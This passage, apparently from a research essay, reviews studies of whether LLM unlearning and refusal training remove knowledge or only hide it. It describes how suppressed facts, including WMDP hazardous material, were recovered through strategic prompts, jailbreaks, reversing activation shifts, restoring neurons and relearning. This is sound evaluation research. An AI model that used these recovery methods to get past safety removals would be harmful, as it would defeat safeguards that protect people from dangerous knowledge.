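Invented facts can also survive unlearning that looks successful. *Forgotten, or just hidden?*, a Microsoft Research post by Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues (November 2026), describes a controlled study in which standard tests suggested that models had forgotten information, but changed questions and strategic prompts suggested otherwise. *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (2026), which appears to be the underlying paper, compares six unlearning methods using 200 fictional authors as test material, as in TOFU.

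Two of the methods, SPUL and ICUL, work through the prompt and leave the weights unchanged, so they cannot remove anything. Their scores for forgetting fell almost to zero as the forget set grew. The methods that change the model did much better on ordinary questions, so the researchers concentrated on those for the harder tests. These tests used eight groups of questions, from direct and multiple-choice questions to role-play, and a second language model repeatedly revised the prompts.

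Researchers recovered supposedly forgotten facts in up to 84.3% of tests, according to eSecurity Planet's *Microsoft Study Finds AI Models Can Reveal Forgotten Facts* (2026). This is the highest rate they found, not an average, and it is not specific to refusal training. An automated judge gives each response a leakage score, and *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* counts any score above 0.2 as a success for the attacker, so a partial leak can be enough.

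A model never trained on these authors might sometimes pass that threshold by guessing, so evaluators need to compare the unlearned model's leakage rate with such a model's rate on the same prompts. Comparing it with the original model's rate also shows how much the unlearning reduced leakage. If the original leaked on 90% of a set of prompts and the unlearned model on 84%, the unlearning had very little effect on those prompts.

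### Parameters that encode a concept

Prompts and retraining show what a model can be made to produce. A more direct approach is to find the parameters that hold a concept and check whether unlearning changed them. Hong, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces*, did this for parameters in each layer's MLP, whose output is a weighted sum:

MLP(x) = m₁(x)v₁ + m₂(x)v₂ + …

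Each v is a fixed list of numbers stored in the weights. Each m is an activation, which depends on the input and sets how much of that v the layer adds to the residual stream. Some of these v vectors make a recognisable group of words more likely, and Hong and colleagues call them concept vectors. One in Llama 2 raises the probability of "Harry", "Hog", "Herm" and "wand".

The researchers searched Llama 2 7B and OLMo 7B, each of which has about 350,000 such vectors. GPT-4 took the 200 words or word fragments that a vector favoured most and rated how clearly they belonged to one subject, and the researchers chose the clearest cases by hand. They then added random noise to each chosen vector and kept the vector only if the model's answers about that subject changed substantially while its answers about other subjects stayed much the same. This left 285 vectors for subjects such as Netflix,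 UFOs and the Olympic Games.

The table shows some of the results for Llama 2. Vector overlap compares the words that a vector favours before and after unlearning. The other columns give the ROUGE similarity between the model's answers before and after. In every column, 1 means no change. MEMIT is a method that edits selected MLP weights directly. In the last row, the researchers damaged the known concept vector with noise.

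| Method | Vector overlap | Answers about the target | Answers about other concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference | 0.988 | 0.372 | 0.449 |
| DPO | 0.983 | 0.377 | 0.461 |
| NPO | 0.985 | 0.392 | 0.471 |
| RMU | 0.999 | 0.410 | 0.459 |
| MEMIT, one version | 0.813 | 0.159 | 0.539 |
| Noise in the concept vector | 0.058 | 0.672 | 0.973 |

An overlap of 0.983 means that about 198 of the 200 top words stayed the same. In OLMo, the fine-tuning methods mostly scored between 0.96 and 0.97, so they left the concept vectors nearly intact. Yet they changed the model's answers a great deal, and changed answers about unrelated concepts almost as much as those about the target. Adding noise to a single vector had a much more selective effect, which confirms that the vector mattered. However, the model could still give part of its old answers from knowledge stored elsewhere.

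A model can suppress a concept by lowering m, the activation, without altering v, the concept vector. Hong and colleagues tested for this with ten concepts in Llama 2. On ordinary questions, the average activation of the concept vectors fell from 2.50 in the original model to 1.42 after DPO. The most effective of six jailbreaks raised it to 2.92, above the original model's 2.50 without a jailbreak. The same jailbreak raised the original model's activation to 4.02, so some suppression remained. One jailbreak, which used a language with little training data, lowered the activation in every model. The researchers suspect that the models store knowledge in other languages partly in different vectors.

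The study's version of DPO trained the model to change the subject rather than refuse. For each question about the target, the preferred reply was a passage about some other concept. The finding probably carries over to refusal training, because training the model to reply "I don't know" instead does not require changing a concept vector. The plain refusal loss puts even less pressure on the model to change one, since it does not include the original answer.

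An intact vector does not prove that all the knowledge is intact. Hong and colleagues chose concepts with clear, localised vectors, and they did not examine attention, which may also store facts. Many small changes elsewhere could add up to a real loss. A concept vector for the prisoner's dilemma would presumably make words such as "suspects" and "defect" more likely. Even destroying that vector might only stop the model from discussing the dilemma by name, leaving it able to compare the two shops' earnings.

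### Choosing a letter and ranking the answers

Multiple-choice tests such as WMDP usually measure whether a model picks the correct letter, which is narrower than whether it contains the knowledge. In the standard procedure, as *Faithful Dual-constrained Erasure for Robust LLM Safety Alignment* (2026) describes it, the prompt lists four answers labelled A to D, and the model's choice is the letter with the highest probability as the next token. The paper treats a lower score as stronger removal, but a model could lose the ability to connect an answer to its letter and still contain the knowledge of which answer is right.

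To check for this, a researcher can leave out the letters and compare the probabilities the model gives to the answers themselves. In an Anthropic study, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined public checkpoints (saved versions) of models after unlearning on WMDP's computer-security questions. They conclude that most of the methods "appear to hide hazardous knowledge rather than remove it". The detailed figures here come from a Chinese news article about the study, 新智元's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026). The methods named in the article include gradient ascent, NPO and CUT, but not refusal training.

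On a test of 1,987 questions, some checkpoints scored close to the 25% expected from guessing when they had to choose a letter. But when the researchers compared the answers' probabilities, 14 of the 23 checkpoints still ranked the right answer first on most of the questions they had answered correctly before unlearning. A never-trained model would also get some of these right, probably more than a quarter, because the questions the original model answered correctly likely include the easiest ones to guess. Even so, the letter score alone would have greatly understated how much knowledge several of these models retained.

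A pure refusal gate, by contrast, should leave both the letter score and the ranking of the full answers unchanged. In the gate model from earlier, the gate multiplies the original probability of every reply other than the refusal by the same factor, 1 − g(q). Suppose the original model gives the letters A, B, C and D probabilities of 0.15, 0.70, 0.10 and 0.05. If the gate refuses 99% of the time, these become 0.0015, 0.0070, 0.0010 and 0.0005. The model almost always refuses, but the standard procedure uses only the probabilities of the four letters, and B is still the most probable.

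This matches the "masked knowledge" that Gu and colleagues found after refusal training. It also means a large fall in the letter score needs another explanation. Refusal might interfere with choosing an answer, as Goel and colleagues found in Claude 3.5 Haiku, or the training might have damaged the model or erased the knowledge. Ranking the full answers would help show how much of the "I don't know" checkpoint's low biology score in the forum study came from trouble choosing letters.

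### Two ways of hiding an answer

Shone and Dunlap also compared the neurons of each unlearned model with those of the original. Each MLP neuron corresponds to one term in the sum above, with activation m and fixed vector v. Each model has about 460,000 neurons. 新智元 describes two main mechanisms.

One mechanism resembles a backdoor, a hidden response that a particular trigger sets off. Here the trigger is text about computer security, which disrupts the model's internal computation. The model works normally on other text. The methods that looked most successful by letter score appeared to rely on this mechanism, so the lowest scores did not indicate the most thorough removal.

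The other mechanism acts near the output. In models trained with gradient ascent, NPO, or the related methods SimNPO and TAR, the right answer seemed to form partway through the layers and then stop being the top candidate shortly before the end. The training had strengthened a group of neurons that were already active on all kinds of text, usually by a factor of 3 to 50 and in TAR by as much as several hundred. This late block resembles the simple refusal gate, although it did not produce a refusal in these models.

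In some checkpoints, returning only a few dozen neurons to their earlier state made some of the suppressed answers rank first again. Anything copied from the original model could bring knowledge with it, but the small number of neurons makes that an unlikely explanation for a broad recovery. In a companion study of individual facts, the researchers deleted 15 of the 18 facts they tried, and each deletion required removing between 44 and 273 neurons. A few dozen neurons could hardly hold the answers to hundreds of questions by themselves, though they could easily control whether the model uses answers stored elsewhere.

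The companion study also suggests how a model behaves when it loses a fact. After the researchers intervened on the neurons involved in recalling that Gabriel García Márquez wrote *One Hundred Years of Solitude*, the model named Jorge Luis Borges, another famous Latin American writer, instead of refusing or saying that it didn't know. Similarly, models never trained on TOFU's forgotten authors usually invent a plausible answer.

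### Reversible shifts and LUNAR

For two methods, K-FADE and CUT, most of the hiding came from a shift in the model's activations along one direction. When the researchers removed this shift on questions about computer security, the share of questions on which the right answer ranked first rose from 32–47% to 72–84%, according to 新智元. Removing the shift adds no facts to the model, so the knowledge must already have been in the weights.

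The starting figures are below one half, so if they refer to the same questions as the main test, these checkpoints were not among the 14 that still ranked most known answers first. Ranking the answers can therefore miss hidden knowledge too, and the other nine checkpoints may not have forgotten anything.

CUT was an early form of RMU, so the result agrees with the earlier finding that RMU unlearning is mostly shallow. It also fits the forum study *probing knowledge recovery in unlearned models*, in which suppressing refusal did not restore an RMU variant's biology score. That study also tried removing a direction associated with the forgotten material itself, and fine-tuning the models on unrelated data. Unrelated data cannot reteach the missing facts, so any recovery after this fine-tuning would be good evidence that the facts had survived.

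Of this evidence, the LUNAR result is the most directly relevant to refusal-based unlearning. A LUNAR model appears to users not to know about the forgotten topics, but reversing the single-direction shift in one such model brought the answers back, so its weights had kept the information.

LUNAR is designed to create a shift, however, whereas refusal training rewards only the final reply and can produce it through any internal change. That change may be a similar shift, since chat models already have directions that lead to refusal. It may also be spread over many components, in which case removing one direction would bring back little even if the knowledge was intact. For a model trained to refuse questions about the prisoner's dilemma, a failed attempt to reverse the refusal would therefore be weaker evidence about whether the knowledge remains than a successful one. The two-shop problem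 might not trigger the shift at all, and the model could then keep solving it without any change needing to be reversed.

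## What does it take to remove the capability as well as the answer?

A refusal-trained model can still answer questions that its refusal training did not cover, and its weights may still hold the information it refuses to give. Better refusal training can teach the model to refuse those questions too without removing the information. To remove the capability, developers seem to need either to rebuild much of the model or to keep the unwanted material out of its training data.

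### Extending refusal with reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a model writes its own replies instead of copying supplied ones, a rule scores them, and training makes the high-scoring replies more likely. *RULE* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) used this to extend refusal beyond the supervised examples, with the famous people in RWKU as the unlearning targets.

They began with a short round of ordinary refusal training, because a model that never refuses gives the scoring rule no refusals to reward. GPT-4o-mini then rewrote the forget questions so that each asked about someone the model was allowed to discuss, for example J.K. Rowling instead of Stephen King. These boundary questions mark where refusal should stop. The reward for a reply y was

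forget question: ½ · [y is a refusal] + ½ · [y names the target]

boundary question: ½ · [y is not a refusal] + ½ · [y resembles the original model's answer]

where each bracket is 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false. The table gives ROUGE scores for Llama 3 8B, multiplied by 100. The first three columns concern the people to be forgotten, so lower is better there.

| Model | Fill-in-the-blank | Direct questions | Adversarial questions | Neighbouring knowledge |
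|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 85.6 | 70.3 | 74.7 | 87.6 |
| Refusal training only | 77.1 | 43.0 | 51.2 | 77.4 |
| With reinforcement learning | 28.0 | 16.8 | 38.3 | 73.7 |

Refusal training alone had little effect on fill-in-the-blank sentences, as Jin and colleagues had also found, but reinforcement learning closed most of that gap. The final model was also trained on about twice as much of the forget data (12% against 6%), which may explain some of the improvement. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the boundary questions with questions about unrelated people, the score for neighbouring knowledge fell sharply, to 23.6.

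As with the refusal loss, a model could score perfectly by learning when to refuse while keeping all its knowledge. Each boundary question differs from its forget question mainly in the name, which encourages the model to use the name as its cue. That cue works when the target is a person. For the prisoner's dilemma, though, a boundary question might ask about the stag hunt, and a model could tell the two apart by name without connecting its refusal to the two shops. The main experiments measured only the model's outputs, so they show that refusal spread further but not whether the model lost any knowledge.

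### Catching forgotten material in the reasoning trace

Reasoning models can reveal a fact in their reasoning before they reach the answer they were trained to refuse. Maccoby and Wang (2026), in *REDaCT*, address this with a system that runs alongside the model without changing its weights. A small classifier checks each sentence of the reasoning trace. When it finds material the model was meant to forget, the system cuts the trace just before that sentence and inserts a corrective embedding, a learned string of numbers that takes the place of words in the model's input. The model then continues from the embedding, which Maccoby and Wang trained to make a refusal the likely continuation.

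The researchers tested REDaCT on R-TOFU's invented authors, using an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 based on Llama. The model refused every question about the authors it was meant to forget and leaked none of the answers. Replies to those questions took 5.9% longer, and performance on other material barely changed. The model also leaked no answers to indirect questions, each drawing on about three of the original ones.

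One method they compared it with was R-TOFU's training to refuse after reasoning. They call this preference optimization, but it is supervised training on traces that end in "I don't know". Its reported refusal rates were 0.741, 0.125 and 0.424 for forget sets of 2, 10 and 20 authors. These rates were calculated only over replies that did not leak the answer, so they overstate how often the model refused.

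| Authors to forget | Replies that leaked the answer | Refusals among the other replies | Refusals among all replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 32.5% | 74.1% | 50% |
| 10 | 68.0% | 12.5% | 4% |
| 20 | 83.5% | 42.4% | 7% |

A model trained to refuse questions about 20 authors still answered most of those questions. Maccoby and Wang consider R-TOFU's original forgetting scores misleading, so they had a language model judge whether each reply revealed the fact.

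REDaCT achieves its better result while leaving the knowledge in the model. With 20 authors to forget, the classifier found forgotten material in the model's first attempt at every question, so the model still contained it. Maccoby and Wang describe the method as mitigation rather than deletion, and anyone who runs the weights without the classifier gets the original model. The classifier also depends on leaks containing material it can recognise. A trace about the two shops might contain only a comparison of earnings, and a classifier that treated this as a leak would also interrupt a lot of ordinary arithmetic.

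### Adding an honest refusal after RMU

A developer can make the knowledge harder to reach before training the model to refuse, rather than relying on refusal training to remove it. Gu and colleagues had good reason to try this. In one of their models, refusal training lowered accuracy on WMDP's biology questions only from 71.1% to 70.7%. RMU brings such scores close to chance, but the resulting model tends to produce made-up answers rather than "I don't know."

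Their method, ReVa, takes a model that RMU has already unlearned and makes a small change to RMU's own loss. For activations h on texts about the forgotten subject, RMU minimises

‖h − c·u‖²

where u is a random direction and c sets how far along it the activations should go. ReVa replaces u with a refusal direction r. To find r, Gu and colleagues asked the RMU model 20 questions that it could not possibly answer, such as how many neurons a particular John Smith has in his brain. They averaged its activations just before it replied. A second term keeps activations on ordinary text close to where they were.

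The ReVa model refused 61% of the biology questions and still refused 45% after being asked whether it was sure, compared with 26% for refusal training on top of RMU. ReVa took about six minutes on two GPUs, instead of three and a half hours for refusal training. But in a longer test with rephrased follow-ups, its refusal rate fell from 64% in the first round to 25% in the fifth.

When Gu and colleagues skipped RMU and applied ReVa to the original model, accuracy stayed at 64.7% and the model refused only about 2% of the questions. The forgetting therefore comes from RMU, while ReVa supplies a suitable reply. The model's "I don't know" is true only to the extent that RMU removed the knowledge, and RMU's unlearning has proved mostly shallow. Gu and colleagues did not test whether further training would bring the knowledge back.

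### Training forgetting and refusal separately

Chen and colleagues train a model to forget and to refuse at the same time, using separate losses. Their three-part method, forget-aware self-distillation (FASD), aims for "honest ignorance", in which a model has lost the answer and admits that it has none.

The behavior channel teaches the refusal, by imitation of a frozen copy that has been told the information is unavailable.

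The knowledge channel lowers the probability of the answer itself. It applies only to the words that carry the fact, such as "Jasper Norwood" in "The person's name is Jasper Norwood". For each token t of those words, let

ρ = log p(t) − log p₀(t)

where p is the model in training and p₀ the frozen copy, both given the question and the correct earlier words. The loss is

−(2/β) · Σ log σ(−βρ)

which is NPO applied to those words alone. Because training supplies the correct earlier words, this loss keeps working even when the model would have refused before reaching them.

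A retain channel protects everything else. On permitted questions, the frozen copy is given the correct answer, and the trained copy learns to match the frozen copy's predictions.

Chen and colleagues tested FASD on MLLMU-Bench, a benchmark of invented people with photographs and biographies. They first taught the models about these people by fine-tuning. The table shows Qwen3-VL-8B's results on 120 four-option questions about people it was meant to forget. In the forced-choice test, the instructions required a letter, so the model could not refuse. A language model graded replies to open questions from 0 to 5 on how well they acknowledged missing information.

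| Version | Accuracy when refusal is possible | Forced-choice accuracy | Quality of refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 61.7% | 64.2% | Not graded |
| Told to refuse, weights unchanged | 0% | 43.3% | Not graded |
| FASD without the knowledge channel | 42.5% | 50.0% | 4.10 |
| FASD without the behavior channel | 53.3% | 58.3% | 1.09 |
| Full FASD | 5.0% | 15.8% | 4.42 |

Without the knowledge channel, the model refused open questions well but still chose the right answer half the time on multiple-choice questions. With both channels, it scored below the 25% expected from guessing. A score below chance can be a sign of hidden knowledge, because a model that reliably avoids the right answer must have some way of identifying it. Chen and colleagues checked for this by presenting the options in four orders. Average accuracy was 27.7%, compared with 56.0% before unlearning. The model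 also didn't consistently rank the right answer last, so an attacker could not recover it by reversing the ranking.

These results are better evidence of forgetting than a refusal rate, but they do not show that each channel does a separate job. The knowledge channel alone lowered forced-choice accuracy by only six points, less than the behavior channel alone. Most of the effect appeared only when Chen and colleagues combined the channels, and the experiments do not explain why. An instruction to refuse, with no change to the weights, also cut forced-choice accuracy from 64.2% to 43.3%, so refusal can lower the score even on a test designed to exclude it.

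Chen and colleagues also tried to get around the refusals. They reworded the questions, added irrelevant text at the beginning, used a jailbreak, and started the model's reply with "The correct answer is:" so that it only had to complete the sentence. Accuracy stayed between 1.7% and 3.9%, slightly below the 5.0% on the unaltered questions. Since guessing would score about 25%, the model must still have been refusing or avoiding the right letter in most cases. The results therefore show that the suppression was robust, but they are much weaker evidence about whether the capability remained.

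The benchmark's own test of generalisation, which combines reworded questions with altered photographs of the same people, gave a less favourable result. Accuracy fell only from 60.8% to 40.0%, and the model's open-ended answers stayed almost as close to the correct ones as before (a ROUGE score of 0.329, down from 0.354). Rewording alone had recovered little, so the altered photographs are the more likely cause. Some of the forgetting seems to have been tied to the particular images used in training. A smaller model, Qwen3-VL-4B, scored only 7.5% on the multiple-choice part of this test, but its open-ended answers were at least as close to the correct ones as before.

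FASD has not been shown to meet the retraining standard. Chen and colleagues did not run a relearning test or compare FASD with a reference model that had never been trained on the forgotten profiles. They could have made this reference with fairly little compute by fine-tuning the original Qwen model on the retained profiles alone. Chance accuracy is only a rough substitute, because a model that had never seen a person's profile might still guess an age or occupation from a photograph better than chance. The models had also learned the profile facts through fine-tuning, which may make those facts easier to erase.

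### Matching the outputs of a never-trained model

In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) deliberately made a model's outputs match those of a model never trained on the forget set. The outputs matched on both the forget set and the retain set, which let them test whether the capability was gone as well.

They trained a language model with 100 million parameters on two billion tokens, half in English and half in Korean. Korean was the skill to be forgotten. A never-trained reference model, which they call the oracle, had the same design but learned only from the English half. They then trained the bilingual model to imitate the reference on text in both languages, by minimising the Kullback–Leibler divergence

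Σ p_ref(t) · log [p_ref(t) / p(t)]

where the sum runs over every possible next token t, p_ref is the reference model's probability and p the imitator's. The divergence is zero only when the two models give identical probabilities. Lee and colleagues also trained a second imitator in the same way, starting from random weights.

Both imitators came very close to the reference. The researchers then trained all three models on Korean for 500 steps. The imitator that had once known Korean relearned it much faster than the reference learned it, while the one that started from random weights learned at about the same pace as the reference. The results were the same at every learning rate for arithmetic, where the models were meant to keep addition and subtraction but forget multiplication and division.

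This is a serious problem for any method that trains only on outputs. Lee and colleagues' imitation training probably only masked Korean with a small change, which further training soon undid. Its loss constrained the probability of every token in the forget texts, whereas refusal training targets only a short reply to each question. If the more demanding target leaves a skill so easy to recover, there is little reason to expect refusal training to remove one.

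The same experiment also shows the limits of behavioral tests. On the tested texts, both imitators would have passed as models that had never learned Korean, and only further training revealed the difference between them.

### Distilling into fresh or damaged weights

Training one model to imitate another is called distillation, and developers already use it to make smaller, cheaper models. The imitator that started from random weights relearned slowly, which suggested a way to remove a skill. A developer could suppress the skill with ordinary unlearning, then distil the resulting model into one with random weights, which has none of the original model's structure.

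Lee and colleagues tried this with three unlearning methods: gradient difference, RMU and maximum entropy, which makes the model's predictions on forget texts as evenly spread as possible. In every case the distilled model relearned the skill more slowly than the unlearned model it came from, and in some cases it was nearly as slow as the reference. Distillation gave more protection when the initial unlearning suppressed the skill more fully. In arithmetic, RMU left 6.8% accuracy on multiplication and division, compared with 1.3% for maximum entropy, and distillation gave less protection after RMU.

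None of these methods trains refusals, and distillation may work less well after refusal training because the new model learns whatever the old one still expresses. Suppose a model says "I don't know" when asked about the prisoner's dilemma but correctly predicts what the two shops will charge. If the texts used for distillation include problems like that, the new model will learn to solve them too. Most of those texts would also be ordinary documents rather than questions, and a refusal-trained model may continue an article about the dilemma just as well as before. In that case, refusals would make up only a small part of what the new model learns from it.

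Predictions that seem harmless can still contain information a model was meant to forget. Suppose a company has data centres in two cities, and a developer wants the model to forget one of them. When a permitted text mentions the other city, a model that has learned both locations may give each a high probability. A second model trained on those probabilities, and not just on the text, can learn both locations. Lee's group saw a related failure with a small model that wrote children's stories. They made it unlearn how to tell stories involving trees, but a smaller model distilled from it quickly relearned the skill.

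Distilling into random weights costs nearly as much as training a new model. To reduce the cost, Lee and colleagues developed UNDO, which damages the unlearned model instead of starting again. The damaged weights are

θ_new = (1 − α) · θ_unlearned + α · β · N

where N is random noise, β sets its strength, and α sets how much of the old model to give up. At α = 0 nothing changes, and at α = 1 only noise remains. Distillation then repairs the damage until the model regains at least 95% of its performance on retained material.

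Models that were damaged more resisted relearning better but took longer to repair. Korean became noticeably harder to relearn at α = 0.2, while arithmetic needed an α of at least 0.55. At its strongest setting, UNDO matched a model retrained on perfectly filtered data with 60% to 80% of the compute, and it needed labels for only 0.01% of the training data. Settings that used about 30% of the compute gave only half the resistance.

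Those results come from small models that the researchers trained themselves. On Gemma 2 2B, a public model with two billion parameters, UNDO made WMDP's biology and computer-security material harder to relearn, but it lowered MMLU scores by nearly five points on average. Other methods achieved a similar balance between forgetting and general ability. Lee and colleagues think they did too little repair, because they could distil on text amounting to only 0.015% of the model's original training data. That is plausible, but we can't tell from this experiment how well a full repair would have worked.

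### The case against cheap removal

Bruce Lee, the study's lead author, has drawn a more pessimistic conclusion than the paper's. He suspects that no efficient method applied after training will remove a capability in a way that withstands a determined attacker. He argues that training finds weights that help to predict text, and that the same weights end up supporting many abilities instead of each ability being stored separately. What people regard as one capability is a consequence of that shared structure, so removing it means rebuilding the structure, which takes more work the more has to change. On this view, damaging the model is necessary for robust removal but does not guarantee it.

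The output-matching experiment supports the first part of this argument, that good behavior can leave the old structure in place. It does not prove that every low-compute method will fail, since a method could target the weights directly instead of the outputs. Isolated facts may also be easier to remove than skills, as Deeb and Roger's experiments with random birth years and Shone and Dunlap's deletions of single facts suggest.

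Reasoning about the prisoner's dilemma looks more like a general skill, such as knowing Korean or multiplying, than a single fact, such as a birth year. A model can use the same ability to compare payoffs in problems about prices, votes and traffic, so any change large enough to remove it would probably damage much that the developer wants to keep. Removing the dilemma's name, the story of the two suspects and Albert Tucker's part in it might be much easier.

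### Keeping the material out of pretraining

The surest way to keep a model from learning something is to leave it out of the training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this for the kind of biology knowledge that WMDP measures. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens, and filtered the data for some of them.

The filter worked in two stages. A simple search flagged documents that contained at least two terms from a list, so more than 90% of the text needed no further checking. A small language model trained as a classifier then checked whether the flagged documents were about the unwanted subject. One training version skipped the classifier and discarded every flagged document, about 8% of the main training data. Another used the classifier in the last phase of training to keep harmless documents that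 the search had flagged.

The filtered models had little of the unwanted knowledge, and O'Brien and colleagues saw no loss in other abilities. When the researchers trained them further on the subject that had been filtered out, the models resisted relearning it for up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens, more than ten times as long as safeguards added after training. This is a much tougher test than the 500 steps that Lee and colleagues used, although the models, subjects and measures differ too much for a direct comparison.

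Filtering itself used less than 1% of the compute needed for training, which makes it attractive to a developer who is about to train a new model. But a developer who wants to remove something from an existing model would have to repeat the whole training run. UNDO takes less compute than retraining, though the amount is still considerable.

A filter can remove only what it recognises, so a list of terms would miss texts that describe the prisoner's dilemma as a price war without naming it. O'Brien and colleagues preferred to discard too much rather than too little. That is easier to justify for a narrow branch of biology than for an idea that appears throughout economics and everyday life.

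Two methods from 2026 also act during pretraining. Anthropic's GRAM uses removable modules, and DETER, from November, suppresses unwanted capabilities. An earlier technique, gradient routing, reserves some of the model's parameters for a chosen subject and directs what the model learns from texts on that subject into them. Deleting those parameters after training should then remove the capability and leave the rest of the model working. The developer must still choose the subject before training, and the deletion works only if the remaining parameters have not learned the same thing from unlabelled texts.

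O'Brien and colleagues found that even successfully filtered models could use the missing knowledge when it appeared in the prompt, as it might after a web search. Circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a model's activations on harmful material, helped prevent this. But none of the defences they tested worked against an attacker who combined further training with supplied information. Similarly, a model that had never encountered the prisoner's dilemma could read a short explanation of it and apply it to the two shops.

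## How can a claim of removal be tested, and when is suppression enough?

No method applied to a finished language model comes with a proof of removal, so a developer who claims removal has to rely on tests. *Capability Control Should be a Separate Goal From Alignment* (Siddiqui, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2026) treats certifying that a capability is absent, and not just failing to appear, as an open problem. Other recent studies suggest precautions that together make a fairly demanding test. Most of these studies examined methods other than refusal training, but the precautions apply to any method.

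### Fixing the claim

A developer should first write down what the model is supposed to have lost. Prompts are enough to test the claim that the model no longer answers questions about the prisoner's dilemma, because that claim is about outputs. The claim that the model can no longer reason about such situations is about a capability, so testing it also calls for structural queries and a never-trained reference model. Yoon and colleagues recommend stating the guarantee and the reference model together, because evidence for one claim may be irrelevant to another.

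The developer must also decide what the target includes before testing, because anyone who decides after seeing the results can make almost any model pass. Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) point out in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* that a developer can remove particular images of Spider-Man from the training data, but must decide whether photographs of people in Spider-Man costumes also count. A developer removing the prisoner's dilemma must similarly decide whether a news story about a price war belongs in the forget set.

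The same applies to the pass mark, which the reference model should be able to meet. Yang and Yeung (2026), in *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration*, taught invented facts to small open models and trained matching reference models without the facts to be forgotten. When they applied a set of fixed thresholds to the references, only 1 of 45 passed. The thresholds were wrong, since removal is supposed to produce a model like the reference.

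A test of removal also requires that the original model knew the material to be forgotten. In *Validity-Gated Evaluation of Multimodal Machine Unlearning*, Khan, Laga and Sohel (2026) interpreted unlearning results only if the original model beat the reference by at least 15 percentage points on the forget set, which is about three standard errors with 100 questions. On one benchmark of invented people, the original model answered 18.9% correctly and the reference 6.2%, a gap too narrow to rank unlearning methods. Another benchmark repeated many questions, with only 1,175 different ones in 4,377 rows, so a random split would have put copies of about half the forgotten questions in the retain set.

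### Writing matched queries

The queries should range from ones that name the concept, such as "What is the prisoner's dilemma?", to ones that don't, such as the problem of the two shops, with intermediate cases between them. They should all use similar answer formats and be about equally hard for the original model. Otherwise, a difference in scores might come from the format or the difficulty.

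The test queries should not repeat wording used in the unlearning. Yang and Yeung found that some unlearned models matched their references closely on the training phrasings, but on new paraphrases gave forgotten facts much higher probabilities than never-learned facts would have received. *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (2026) found the same weakness in narrow question sets. Every method it compared showed worse forgetting on its broader test. The order of the answer options can also matter. When Khan and colleagues reordered them, unlearned models correctly answered 25% of the forgotten questions from a science benchmark, compared with 6% for the reference.

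Some of the structural queries should have earnings that favour cooperation, to catch a model that always predicts a price war. The test also needs control problems of similar difficulty that are unrelated to the dilemma, such as working out which of two phone contracts is cheaper. A large fall in performance on these would indicate general damage.

### Scoring refusals separately

A model that refuses and a model that guesses wrongly both score zero for accuracy, so the test must record refusals, wrong answers and correct answers separately. Chen and colleagues' automated judge scored refusal and leakage of the true answer separately. A wrong answer that did not reveal the truth got a low refusal score but still counted as forgetting. *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers* (2025) also separates plausible false answers from fabricated or incoherent ones.

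Automatic scorers need checking too. Gu and colleagues detected refusals by searching for expressions such as "I don't know" and "unable to answer". When a language model judged 4,000 replies, 87.6% of those the search had flagged were refusals, and the search had found 90.6% of all refusals. But the search also flagged sentences that open with "No", so it could mistake "No, the shops will not keep their prices high" for a refusal.

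Khan and colleagues suggest checking a scorer by also scoring the replies against a wrong answer. One lenient scorer accepted any reply that contained the right letter. When the prompt left out the options, an untrained model scored 87% against the right letters and 84% against wrong ones, so the scorer barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones.

### Comparing three models

The scores only become informative next to those of the original model and a never-trained one. The numbers below are invented.

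| Queries | Original | Refusal-trained | Never-trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct name | 90% | 2% | 5% |
| Structural (200 queries) | 80% | 78% | 35% |

The never-trained model solves 35% of the structural queries through general reasoning and luck, so only the other 45 points of the original model's score are an advantage it learned from the forget set. The share of that advantage that survives is

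surviving share = (refusal-trained − never-trained) / (original − never-trained)

or (78 − 35) / (80 − 35), which is about 96%. Someone who looked only at the direct-name queries would have concluded that the model had forgotten everything. Kaleem (2026), in *Compared to What?*, uses a scale of the same form, on which 0 is a never-taught model and 1 is a model known to have the knowledge.

With 200 questions, the standard error of a score p is √(p(1 − p)/200), or about 2.9 points for 78% and 3.4 points for 35%. The refusal-trained model's lead of 43 points over the never-trained model has a 95% margin of about 9 points, so chance cannot explain it. The estimate of the surviving share is less precise. If the three scores were independent, its 95% interval would run from about 78% to 113%. A share above 100% means that the refusal-trained model outperformed the original.

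A paired analysis can give a narrower interval, because all three models answered the same questions. Suppose the original solved 8 questions that the refusal-trained model missed, and the refusal-trained model solved 4 that the original missed. The two models then disagree on only 12 questions, and the interval narrows to about 88% to 103%.

Neither interval accounts for random variation in training the reference. Yang and Yeung trained several references on the same data and found that their results on individual facts could differ considerably. This variation hardly matters in the example, where a reference score of 30% or 40% would still give a surviving share of about 95%. It matters more when forgetting is partial. If the refusal-trained model scored 50%, the share would be 33% with the original reference, 40% with a reference score of 30%, and 25% with a reference score of 40%.

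### Why a score can be too low

On the direct-name queries, the refusal-trained model scores 2% and the never-trained model scores 5%. Removal alone would leave the refusal-trained model guessing about as well as the never-trained one, so something is also preventing correct guesses. If the control problems show no general damage, the likely cause is suppression, though this does not prove that the model still has the knowledge. In the example, the evidence for surviving knowledge comes from the structural queries.

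The gap must also be larger than chance would produce. With 200 direct-name queries, scores of 2% and 5% would mean 4 and 10 correct answers, which is not enough to establish a difference, but the same percentages on 1,000 queries would be enough. The few questions the model answers can also help. If it refused 190 of the 200, got 4 right and got 6 wrong, it was right on 40% of those it answered. If a never-trained model got almost none of the same ten right, the developer would have good reason to suspect hidden knowledge.

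Kaleem found a similar effect in the probabilities that models assign to answers. He taught two small language models the birth cities of invented people, then applied unlearning. A model that was never taught these facts should not systematically give a person's assigned city a lower probability than other cities, but every unlearned model gave that city a much lower probability than the never-taught model did. Part of the drop was general damage, because the unlearned models usually also gave lower probabilities to the assigned cities of people none of the models had been taught about. The drop was larger for the people whose cities had been unlearned. None of these models had been trained to refuse.

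### Adding a relearning test

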